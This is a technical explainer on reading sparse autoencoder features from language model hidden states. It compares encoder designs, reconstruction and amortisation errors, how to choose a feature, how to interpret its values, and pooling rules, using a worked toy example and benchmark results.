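A fixed $k$ gives a comma as many active features as a rare technical term. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead limit the total number of active features across a batch of tokens. For $n$ tokens, the encoder keeps the $n \times k$ largest values in the batch, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. On Gemma 2 2B, this gave better reconstructions than TopK at every $k$ they compared.

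If the four example tokens form one batch with $k = 1$, the four largest values stay nonzero. These are 1.5 and 0.7 at token 1, and 1.0 and 0.7 at token 3. Feature 3 is active again at token 1, and token 4 has no active features. If tokens 2 and 4 instead form their own batch, two values stay nonzero, and these are token 4's two positive values. Feature 3's value at token 4 is therefore 0 in the first batch and 0.26 in the second.

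That would be unacceptable when measuring text, because a sentence's score would depend on which other sentences the computer happened to process with it. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold $\theta$, the average over many batches of the smallest positive value that survived. For the two batches above, it would be $(0.7 + 0.26)/2 = 0.48$. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the resulting rule as

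$$f_{t,j} = p_{t,j} \quad \text{if } p_{t,j} > \theta, \qquad \text{otherwise } 0$$

This is a JumpReLU encoder in which all features share one threshold. A feature's value no longer depends on other tokens or other features, so feature 3 is 0 at token 4 in any batch.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that BatchTopK thresholds are much higher than JumpReLU's, and argues that a single threshold shared by all features can be too strict for some and too lenient for others. JumpReLU can adjust each feature's threshold separately, which may be why it performs better when many features are active at once.

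The table shows what each choice does to feature 3.

| Encoder | Feature 3 at tokens 1 to 4 | What a zero means |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.7, 0, 1.0, 0.26 | the pre-activation is zero or negative |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | 0.7, 0, 1.0, 0 | it is at or below the feature's own threshold |
| TopK, $k = 1$ | 0, 0, 1.0, 0 | another feature was stronger, or the value was negative |
| BatchTopK with $\theta = 0.48$ | 0.7, 0, 1.0, 0 | it is at or below the shared threshold |

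The example holds the weights fixed to isolate the effect of $\sigma$. In practice, each design also leads to different weights, so there is no simple way to convert between ReLU and TopK dictionary values.

### What the coefficients leave out

The decoder never rebuilds the hidden state exactly. What remains is the reconstruction error:

$$e_t = x_t - \hat{x}_t$$

The coefficients do not describe the error $e_t$. At token 2 in the example, all three coefficients are zero, so with no decoder offset the whole hidden state $(0, 0.4)$ is error. That hidden state points exactly along feature 2's encoder row, but it is too small to overcome the bias.

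In real models, the error can be large. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Adding features reduces the error only up to a point. OpenAI fitted a formula for how the error of its GPT-4 dictionaries depends on the number of features and on $k$. According to that formula, even an infinitely large dictionary would leave about 20% of the variance unexplained at $k = 32$, and about 17% at $k = 256$. OpenAI tentatively suggests that some of the remainder may be unstructured noise that a dictionary can't capture.

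Reconstruction errors of the same size can affect a model's predictions by different amounts, so OpenAI measured the effect directly. When it replaced GPT-4's hidden states with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on a more common measure, but 0% on that scale is the performance with the hidden states set to zero, which damages predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

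Using coefficients instead of hidden states seems to reduce performance much less on simple classification tasks. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on eight text datasets, for tasks such as recognising professions, news topics and programming languages. On Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.6% with the hidden states and 94.6% with all the coefficients of a TopK dictionary. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, both averaged 92.2%. However, these properties are common and easy to recognise, and a classifier can make up for a missing coefficient by combining many others, which someone reading a single feature cannot do.

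### A fast approximation to sparse coding

The encoder makes another kind of error that has nothing to do with what the dictionary contains. Given a fixed dictionary, classical sparse coding searches for the best sparse code for each hidden state separately:

$$\min_{f \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2} \Big\lVert x_t - \sum_j f_j v_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

Suppose the decoder directions in the example equal the encoder rows, with no offset. For a very small $\lambda$, the best code is essentially $(2, 0, 0)$ for token 1 and $(0, 0, 1.5)$ for token 3. Each code reconstructs its hidden state almost perfectly with a single feature. The ReLU encoder activated two features at token 1 and three at token 3, and its reconstructions were worse. For token 1 it gives $1.5 \times (1, 0) + 0.7 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.92, 0.56)$, but the second coordinate of the hidden state is 0.

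Matching pursuit, an old sparse coding algorithm, finds the better codes by picking the direction with the largest dot product, subtracting that feature's contribution, and repeating on what is left. At token 1, the dot products are 2, 0 and 1.2, so the algorithm picks feature 1 and subtracts $(2, 0)$. Nothing remains, so feature 3 stays at zero. Its dot product of 1.2 came entirely from its overlap with feature 1. An ordinary encoder cannot reproduce this effect, called explaining away, because it computes every dot product once, from the original hidden state.

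Even a full search can fail to identify a single sparsest code. Token 4 has two exact codes with two features each, $(1, 0.2, 0)$ and $(0.85, 0, 0.25)$. The L1 penalty favours the second because its coefficients add up to 1.1 instead of 1.2, but a rule that only counts active features ranks them equally. Feature 3 is therefore either absent or weakly present, depending on how one measures sparsity.

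Finding the best code exactly is intractable for large dictionaries, and even approximate searches take many steps per token. An SAE replaces these searches with an encoder that is trained once to predict good codes in a single step. Statisticians call this amortised inference, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE this way. The difference between the encoder's code and the best one is called the amortisation gap. It disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to find the best code for every hidden state.

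*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the standard encoder is not flexible enough to recover the true codes. The proof assumes that two or more features can be active together, and that the hidden state contains enough information to recover them. The pre-activations are a linear function of $d$ numbers, so they span at most $d$ dimensions, while the true codes are spread over all $m$. Applying $\sigma$ to each pre-activation separately is not enough to recover the codes.

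In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for single features. If two features' directions overlap without being parallel, no function of one fixed dot product can give the exact probability that one of them is present. This result applies to ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold. The proof doesn't apply to TopK, because whether a TopK feature fires depends on all the others, but this doesn't make TopK's choices optimal.

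### Whether a better search gives better readings

The gap exists, but attempts to close it have had mixed results. O'Neill and colleagues first used artificial data with 16 known features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. Sparse coding, which searches for the codes step by step, recovered the true codes more than 10% better than an SAE. They then trained three kinds of dictionary on GPT-2 and had GPT-4o describe features and predict when they would fire. The median score was about 0.6 for both ordinary SAE features and sparse coding, and 0.83 for an SAE whose encoder had an extra hidden layer. The team had not tuned its sparse coding method for data on that scale, so the sparse coding score is less informative.

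Another approach keeps a trained dictionary and replaces only its encoder. In Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024), Lewis Smith did this using gradient pursuit, a variant of matching pursuit that, at every step, readjusts the coefficients already chosen. When put into the model, the resulting reconstructions damaged its predictions less than the encoder's did at the same sparsity. Smith also compared the two methods' values for one feature and found that they agreed closely where the feature was strong but were almost uncorrelated where it was weak. Based on this one feature, a high value probably reflects the hidden state, while a low one may depend as much on the encoder.

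Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the dictionary is often the bigger problem. They made artificial data in which certain pairs of concepts never occurred together in training, then tested recovery on those pairs. Running an iterative search on an SAE's dictionary did not meaningfully improve on the SAE's own encoder. With the true dictionary, the same search led to about 97% accuracy on the unseen pairs, even with 10,000 concepts. The SAE's learned directions were substantially wrong, and no choice of coefficients could fix that. This is compatible with Smith's result, because a better search can rebuild hidden states more accurately even from directions that don't match the true concepts.

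Using search during training as well does not guarantee a better dictionary. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a matching pursuit encoder. These dictionaries reconstructed hidden states better than BatchTopK dictionaries of equal sparsity, but classifiers that used one or 16 of their features performed worse. The matching pursuit dictionaries also had more feature absorption, a fault explained in a later section. Training took about 24 hours instead of about two, and Chanin does not recommend them for practical interpretability work.

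Vafaii and colleagues had more success with BeFOND, which runs ten search steps per hidden state and speeds up the dictionary's learning of rare features. With a dictionary of 524,000 features for Gemma-2-2B, classifiers using a single feature averaged 78.9% accuracy over 113 tasks. The best conventional dictionary trained on the same data reached 77.4%, as did Google's Gemma Scope dictionary, which was trained on 160 times as much data. Another iterative method, with a more standard way of learning the dictionary, reached only 75.1%, so the gain can't come from searching alone. For someone who only wants to detect a concept, the gain of 1.5 percentage points is modest.

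In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) use no learned encoder. They build a dictionary from the model's own hidden states, adding those that matching pursuit reconstructs worst from the existing entries. The method is meant for models without a published dictionary, because training an SAE takes a lot of compute. For models that have one, the dictionary's own encoder is the sensible default, especially since published labels usually describe the text on which that encoder activates each feature.

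### Dictionaries of different sizes

A text's coefficients also depend on how many features the dictionary has. Suppose the example dictionary gains a fourth feature with encoder row $(0.96, 0.28)$ and a bias of $-0.5$. At token 4, its pre-activation is 0.516, just above feature 1's 0.5. TopK with $k = 1$ then keeps only feature 4, so feature 1's coefficient drops from 0.5 to zero even though its weights are unchanged.

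In practice, researchers train a larger dictionary from scratch, so all the weights differ too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that several narrower features in a large dictionary may replace one broad feature of a small one. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries to get their own feature. A text about an obscure bridge might therefore activate a general bridge feature in a small dictionary and a specific one in a large dictionary. A concept that the model represents clearly may lack a feature because the dictionary is too small.

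### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Two dictionaries of the same size can differ considerably even when they are trained on the same hidden states in the same order. Training starts from random weights, and the loss has many local minima, so different starting points lead to different dictionaries. To measure this, Paulo and Belrose took two dictionaries for the outputs of MLP blocks and paired up their features twice, once by encoder row and once by decoder direction, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

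Dictionaries trained with different seeds shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features per dictionary, but only 30% for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000. The overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as $k$ increased, and it rose with longer training. ReLU dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK dictionaries of the same sparsity. Adding more seeds only slowly reduced the share of unmatched features. With nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

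Some of the unmatched features are easy to interpret. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it fired. Its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. Someone who searched only the second dictionary for a legal citation feature might have wrongly concluded that the model had no such feature.

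Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 features, on the residual stream of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. A match again required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, but they compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared in nearly every dictionary, while a smaller group almost never did. The smaller dictionaries and the different model probably explain much of the higher figure, since Paulo and Belrose found that changing the matching method made little difference to their own results.

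The unstable features matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable features from the reconstructions, then four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features fire less often. Removing the stable features did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable descriptions and 32% of the stable ones. Features for broader properties of a text are therefore more likely than features for word fragments to have a counterpart in another dictionary.

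Taken together, unstable features occupy much the same region of the space of hidden states in every dictionary, but each dictionary divides that region differently. For example, the hidden state of token 3, $(0.9, 1.2)$, needs two coefficients, 0.9 and 1.2, with the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, but only one, 1.5, with the directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$. Both pairs span the same plane and describe the hidden state exactly, but no coefficient in one corresponds to a coefficient in the other.

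Training a second dictionary from a different seed is a useful check on a finding that rests on one feature. Published collections don't always allow this check. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google used the same seed for every dictionary in Gemma Scope, so agreement between neighbouring layers may partly reflect the shared starting point. As an alternative, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and used the features that reappeared most often to start a new dictionary. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed hidden states almost as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features.

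## Picking out one feature and reading its value

For each token, the encoder produces tens of thousands of coefficients, without indicating which of them, if any, corresponds to the concept a researcher cares about. The researcher has to pick a feature before reading its value, and the several ways of picking one can lead to different features for the same concept.

### Searching the labels

The quickest way to find a feature is to search the published labels for a description that matches the concept. Jiang and colleagues start from a plain-language query, such as "tone", and keep the features whose labels relate to it.

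A label search works only if the dictionary has a feature for the concept and that feature has an accurate label. Jiang and colleagues found only 61,521 labels for their dictionary of 65,536 features, possibly because Goodfire had removed many harmful features. A search for a harmful concept might therefore find nothing even though the dictionary has a feature for it. Labels also rest on small samples. In the recipe they followed, a language model sees ten phrases on which the feature fires and ten on which it does not. When they compared the answers of different models, they wrote new labels for the top 200 features to reduce the damage from bad ones. (A later section covers how labels are written and tested.)

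### Ranking what fires on a prompt

Another way to find a concept's feature is to run the model on a text that clearly expresses the concept and sort the features by their values at one token. Templeton and colleagues did this at the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The Golden Gate Bridge feature ranked first, followed by features for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases involving "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. The ranking reduced 34 million candidates to a handful, but a person still had to choose among them.

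They also used the method to look for gaps in their dictionaries. For each concept, they took the five most active features at the last token of a short prompt, had Claude explain what those features fire on, and asked a person whether any explanation specifically matched the concept. In the largest dictionary, they found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list every borough.

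This approach assumes that the concept's feature will be among the strongest at the chosen token, but the strongest features often relate to punctuation, syntax or particular words instead. In one example, Claude had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five whose removal most affected the answer, but they ranked only 97th and 70th by how strongly they fired across the prompt.

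### Contrasting texts with and without the concept

Comparing texts can filter out irrelevant features. Templeton and colleagues kept features that fired on every prompt in a set about the concept and on none in a set about something else. Jiang and colleagues compared whole datasets by calculating the share of documents in each where a feature fires, then ranking features by the difference between datasets.

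The test used film descriptions of different genres and answers written in different tones. GPT-5 rated how closely the labels of the top five features matched the known difference, giving 1 for the same meaning and 0.5 for a related one. The averages were 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. Some matches were indirect. For an "organized" tone, for example, the top feature's label was about transitions between questions and answers in educational content.

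Comparing texts about a concept with other texts isolates the concept only if the two sets are otherwise alike. For example, if the texts about dogs come from a web forum and the others from newspapers, features for forum posts will rank highly too.

### Choosing the best separator on labelled examples

With enough labelled texts, one can test every feature as a classifier and keep the best. *Feature Hedging* (2025) uses this method to evaluate dictionaries, recording how accurately the best feature detects each concept. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, includes the method as one of its tests.

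The method requires correct labels and, like any contrast, examples that differ mainly in the concept. It also assumes that one feature is enough. For broad concepts such as animals, *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps several features, the ones that correlate most strongly with the concept's label. *ESSI* (2026), which searches for concepts in images, looks for the smallest number of features, up to 64, that gives 95% of the accuracy of a classifier using all the features.

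The best feature also depends on how one scores the candidates. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They used a variant of the F1 score. Ordinary F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that have the concept) and recall (the share of texts with the concept that get flagged). Let $r$ be the recall and $q$ the share of texts without the concept that the feature wrongly flags. The variant is then

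$$F_1^c = \frac{2r}{2r + \frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\, q + (1-r)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is an assumed share of texts with the concept. Suppose feature A flags 60% of texts with the concept and 0.1% of the others, while feature B flags 90% and 1%. At $\pi_0 = 0.5$, B wins by 0.94 to 0.75. At $\pi_0 = 0.001$, the value that Jørgensen and Hansen chose, A wins by 0.46 to 0.15, because false alarms count 999 times as much.

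### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared choosing a feature by its label with choosing one using labelled data. Their benchmark covers the residual stream in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B (layers 10 and 20) and Gemma-2-9B (layers 20 and 31). For each layer, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features. This ought to favour the dictionary, because every concept comes with a feature that should detect it.

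The training set for each concept has 144 texts. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 of them, each working the concept into an answer to a random instruction. The other 72, shared by all concepts, are ordinary responses from the Gemma model. The test set has about 72 more texts, including hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in an unrelated sense. For example, if the concept is roots in mathematics, a hard negative might discuss plant roots.

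The three methods that matter most here are:

- **SAE** uses the feature whose label supplied the concept.
- **SAE-A** computes every feature's maximum over each training text and keeps the feature with the highest AUROC on the training set.
- **DiffMean** (difference-in-means) uses no dictionary. It subtracts the average hidden state of the negative texts from that of the positive texts, and scores each token by the dot product of its hidden state with the result.

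The description of the task says that the maximum over a text's tokens gives the text's score, but the results section says the mean. The mean AUROC over the 500 concepts was:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.929 |
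| Word counts | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| SAE-A | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
| SAE | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |

Wu and colleagues also measured F1 after adding 3,600 negative texts per concept, so that only about 1% of texts were positive. The ranking of the methods barely changed.

### How much of the gap comes from selection

Most of the gap between DiffMean and SAE comes from the choice of feature. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, DiffMean beats SAE by 0.191, and SAE-A closes 0.156 of that gap (82%) by choosing a different feature from the same dictionary. At the other three sites, it closes between 89% and 95%. A dictionary can therefore contain a good detector for a concept even when the feature labelled with that concept detects it poorly.

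*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) provides further evidence from a different kind of dictionary. Exemplar Partitioning subtracts a common centre from each hidden state, scales the result to length 1, and sorts it into a region. A new state joins the region of the nearest stored example if the two are close enough, and otherwise becomes the first example of a new region. For each concept, Rumbelow selected a region by SAE-A's rule, scoring each text by the highest cosine similarity between any of its tokens' hidden states and the region's mean.

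With 5,796 regions, this reached 0.937 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Rumbelow compares this with 0.755 for SAE and 0.911 for SAE-A, which match the AxBench table. A dictionary of only 226 regions scored 0.889, while a dictionary of about 16,000 features read by label scored 0.755. Using labelled data to choose from a dictionary seems to matter more than which dictionary is used.

The remaining lead of 0.026 over SAE-A is harder to interpret because the two dictionaries differ in size, training data and scoring method, and because 0.937 is the best score from ten configurations. Half of the ten beat SAE-A, including four of the five that used region means. This result is encouraging for Exemplar Partitioning, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

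Selection can help in several ways. It can correct a wrong label, and Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor SAE result to labels that focus on individual tokens and miss broader ideas. It can also replace a feature that is accurate but too narrow. If a feature fires on a share $r$ of the positive texts and on none of the negative ones, counting ties as half gives

$$\text{AUROC} = r + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - r) = \frac{1 + r}{2}$$

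so a feature that never fires wrongly but misses 49% of the positive texts scores 0.755.

Selection may exploit quirks of the data. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training texts and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so a feature that responds to GPT-4o-mini's style could separate them without detecting the concept. The hard negatives limit this advantage on the test set because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too. Still, a classifier that only counts words does about as well as SAE-A, so the benchmark is probably easier than detecting concepts in natural text.

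A feature that detects a concept well may not be the best one for steering, which means changing a feature's value to push the model's output towards the concept. In AxBench, SAE-A steered slightly worse than SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen got much better steering from features matched to labelled data, close to that of LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. But they kept only the 50 best feature-tag pairs, whereas AxBench requires a feature for every concept on its list. Finding a good feature for a concept chosen in advance is harder than finding some concepts that a dictionary represents well.

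### What a value of 7.3 means

Suppose the chosen feature has a value of 7.3 at some token. This number has no natural unit. Multiplying every hidden state by 10 and adjusting the dictionary to match would turn 7.3 into 73 without changing the text or the model's behaviour.

The size of the feature's contribution to the reconstruction is its coefficient times the length of its direction, so a coefficient of 7.3 gives a contribution of 7.3 if the direction has length 1. The relative size of this contribution depends on the length of the hidden state. Templeton and colleagues rescaled hidden states so that their average squared length equals the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, a typical state would have length 64, and a contribution of 7.3 would be about 11% of that. In a model whose unscaled states typically have length 500, it would be under 2%.

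That comparison shows how large the feature's contribution is, but not whether 7.3 is high for this feature. To judge that, researchers often divide the value by the largest one they have seen for the feature in a corpus. If the maximum is 12, the result is 0.61. This ratio is easy to understand, but its denominator comes from a single token. If a larger corpus contains one token at 40, the same 7.3 becomes 0.18.

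Percentiles are less sensitive to outliers and don't change when the feature is rescaled, but they are ambiguous unless one states whether zeros are included. If a feature fires on 1% of tokens and its median nonzero value is 7.3, then 7.3 is at the 50th percentile of nonzero values but the 99.5th percentile across all tokens. Both percentiles depend on the corpus. A feature for Python code fires often in software and almost never in novels, so a percentile is only informative if the reference texts resemble those under study.

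How often a feature fires also helps show what it could represent. If it fires on 20% of tokens and the proposed concept appears in one text in a thousand, most of its nonzero values must reflect something else. The highest values might still identify the concept, but the feature merely being active would be weak evidence of it.

### When a feature counts as on

The simplest rule is to count a feature as on if its value is above zero at any token. This can be far too lenient for long texts. If a feature has an independent 1% chance of firing on each token, it fires at least once in 87% of 200-token texts. Real firings cluster in particular texts, so the true share is lower, but a feature is still more likely to count as on in a longer text. Jørgensen and Hansen instead measured the share of tokens on which a feature fires and tried cut-offs from 5% to 95%.

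It may also make sense to ignore weak values. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activations of each of four features fitted the feature's description. Strong values fitted well, but weaker ones less so, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature also fired weakly on other bridges and monuments. The team found that setting small values to zero could improve the fit without much harm to the reconstruction.

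With labelled data, one can choose the threshold that gives the best F1. Suppose five texts with the concept score 0, 3.1, 7.3, 9 and 12, and five without it score 0, 0, 0, 1.2 and 4:

| Threshold | F1 with 5 negative texts | F1 with 500 negative texts |
|---|---|---|
| above 0 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| above 2 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| above 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The right-hand column shows the results if there were 100 copies of each negative text. The best threshold rises from 2 to 5, while the AUROC stays at 0.82. A threshold tuned on a balanced sample can therefore fail badly when the concept is rare, and this failure doesn't show up in the AUROC.

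### Comparing values across features and dictionaries

A text can have a value of 7.3 for a dog feature and 4.1 for a cat feature without being more about dogs, because the dog feature may often reach 50 and the cat feature may rarely exceed 5. For the same reason, ranking features by their values on a prompt favours features whose values are usually high. Multiplying each value by the length of its feature's direction makes the sizes of the two contributions comparable, but the model may still represent one concept with longer vectors than the other. Percentiles put both values on the same scale, but they only measure how unusual each value is for its own feature.

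A feature's value also depends on how the dictionary divides a concept among features. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two related features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A sentence about the city's hills may activate a narrow feature in the largest dictionary, and that feature's value need not match the broad feature's value in the smallest. Adding up the values of the eleven features doesn't solve this, because the features' directions overlap and each encoder applies its own cut-offs.

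Rescaling the input can change which features a dictionary learns, even when the input carries the same information. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, showed this with artificial data built from known directions. They stretched some dimensions up to 100 times as much as others, so errors there counted up to 10,000 times as much in training. The average cosine similarity between learned and true directions was 0.506 on the stretched data and 0.913 after they undid the stretching. When they generated the known directions in the stretched space instead, undoing the stretching made recovery worse. Dividing the feature values by a constant after training can't correct for this, because the features themselves differ.

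### The coefficient and the plain projection

Some researchers skip the encoder and project the hidden state onto the feature's decoder direction:

$$\text{projection} = \frac{v_j \cdot x_t}{\lVert v_j \rVert}$$

The projection onto a feature's direction looks similar to the feature's coefficient but can behave quite differently. In the made-up dictionary from the previous section, if feature 3's direction equals its encoder row, $(0.6, 0.8)$, its projections at the four tokens are 1.2, 0.32, 1.5 and 0.76, while its ReLU coefficients are 0.7, 0, 1.0 and 0.26. The encoder subtracts 0.5 from each projection and replaces the negative result with zero. A projection is almost never exactly zero, and it can be negative, so it doesn't indicate by itself whether a feature is on.

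In trained dictionaries, a feature's encoder row usually differs from its direction, which helps reduce interference from other features. Suppose a hidden state contains an amount $a$ of a concept along $(1, 0)$ and an amount $c$ of something else along $(0.6, 0.8)$. The projection onto the concept's direction is $a + 0.6c$, so if the concept is absent and $c = 5$, the projection is still 3. An encoder row of $(1, -0.75)$ gives $a$ exactly, because its dot product with $(0.6, 0.8)$ is $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. With many more features than dimensions, no row can cancel out all the other features, but training can reduce the interference that matters most.

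A projection also includes the component that all hidden states share. Rumbelow subtracts a common centre because any two hidden states otherwise look alike. An encoder can account for this shared component in its bias.

However, the encoder's zeros can be a disadvantage when ranking texts. If the feature never passes its threshold in either of two texts, both score zero, even if one came much closer. DiffMean and Exemplar Partitioning have no such cut-off, which may explain part of their lead over SAE-A. Scoring the AxBench texts by projection onto the directions of SAE-A's chosen features would help show how much of that lead comes from the cut-off and how much from better directions.

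## Pooling rules and what each one measures

A text of $T$ tokens gives $T$ values of the chosen feature, and a pooling rule turns them into the single number $a_j(s)$. The table applies the common rules to feature 3 of the made-up dictionary, whose ReLU values over four tokens were 0.7, 0, 1.0 and 0.26. The last column keeps only the largest coefficient at each token, so feature 3's values become 0, 0, 1.0 and 0.

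| Rule | Formula | Question it answers | All coefficients | Largest per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $\max_t f_{t,j}$ | Did the feature fire strongly anywhere? | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum | $\sum_t f_{t,j}$ | How much did it fire in total? | 1.96 | 1.0 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t f_{t,j}$ | How densely did it fire? | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Last token | $f_{T,j}$ | What does the model hold at the end? | 0.26 | 0 |
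| Share active | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbf{1}[f_{t,j} > 0]$ | On how much of the text did it fire? | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Jiang and colleagues reduce a feature's maximum activation to a yes or no, which records only whether a document contains the concept. A sum also counts repetition. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a search engine on SAE features and chose the sum because repeated weak activations add up to useful evidence, which a maximum discards.

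The mean ranks texts of equal length exactly as the sum does, but it measures density. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, tested this kind of measure on synthetic paragraphs that varied in how many sentences were about a concept, such as environmental matters. The mean-pooled score of a linear probe tracked the number of those sentences better than a score based on concept vectors did. The probe took hidden states as input, but the same logic applies to a feature's values.

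The last value depends on what the model has carried forward to the final position. In the toy text it is only 0.26, although the feature reached 1.0 one token earlier. A detector built for the last position may also work badly elsewhere. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted on last-token hidden states and scored texts by the maximum over all tokens. The AUROC fell in all six cases, by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. This suggests reading a feature with the same rule that was used to select it. It doesn't show that the maximum is a worse rule in general, since the paper did not fit any directions on all token positions.

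### Top-N selection and learned weights

The last column of the table uses top-N selection with a small $N$. This method keeps the $N$ largest coefficients at each token and then sums each feature over the text. Gallifant and colleagues tried it with $N = 20$ and $N = 50$. Selection makes features compete, as a TopK encoder does, even when the encoder treats each feature separately.

Their default skips the selection, sums all the values, and records a 1 if the sum exceeds 1 and a 0 otherwise. Feature 3 sums to 1.96 on the full codes, so it gets a 1, but after selection it sums to exactly 1.0 and would get a 0. This rule differs from a threshold on the maximum because it would count a feature as "on" with two tokens at 0.6 but not with a single token at 0.9.

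Attention pooling learns from labelled texts how much each token should count. For one feature it could take the form

$$a_j(s) = \sum_{t} \alpha_t f_{t,j}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_i e^{q \cdot x_i}}$$

where $q$ is a learned vector and the weights add up to 1. The question this rule answers depends on the training labels, so the result is harder to interpret than a maximum or a mean.

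A simpler version, listed among the probe types in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), computes the weights from the token scores themselves by replacing $q \cdot x_t$ with $f_{t,j}/\phi$, where $\phi$ is a temperature. The result approaches the mean as $\phi$ grows and the maximum as $\phi$ approaches zero. For feature 3, it is 0.64 at $\phi = 1$ and 0.99 at $\phi = 0.1$.

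### How a change of rule reorders texts

Suppose a feature for dogs is active in three texts. Text A has 20 tokens, and the feature has a value of 5 at one of them and 0 at the others. Text B is a message of four tokens, each with a value of 2. Text C has 100 tokens, 20 of them with a value of 1.

| Text | Maximum | Sum | Mean | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **5** | 5 | 0.25 | 5% |
| B | 2 | 8 | **2** | **100%** |
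| C | 1 | **20** | 0.2 | 20% |

Each text ranks first under at least one rule. The maximum ranks them A, B, C, and the sum reverses that order. Whether text A is "more about dogs" than text C depends on whether we choose to count one clear mention more than twenty faint ones.

Pooling can keep more than one number per feature. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), which uses SAE features to choose training data, records each feature's mean and maximum separately for the prompt and the solution, giving four values per example. A high maximum with a low mean suggests a brief signal, while a similar maximum and mean suggest a steady one.

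### The assumption behind the maximum

Machine learning has a name for the problem of judging a whole from its parts, multiple-instance learning. The whole is a bag and its parts are instances, so here a text is a bag of tokens. Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), in *Multiple Instance Learning*, give the standard assumption as follows: a bag is positive if at least one instance is positive, and negative if all its instances are negative. The maximum implements this rule exactly, because

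$$\max_t f_{t,j} > \theta \quad \text{holds exactly when} \quad f_{t,j} > \theta \text{ for at least one } t$$

The assumption is close to the definition of "mentions dogs". It fits "is written formally" much less well, since one stiff phrase doesn't make a chatty message formal. Carbonneau and colleagues use pictures to show two other ways it can fail. A beach needs both sand and water, since sand alone could be a desert and water alone could be the sea. A traffic jam needs many cars, even though each car is a positive instance. They group such cases under the collective assumption, where several instances together determine the label.

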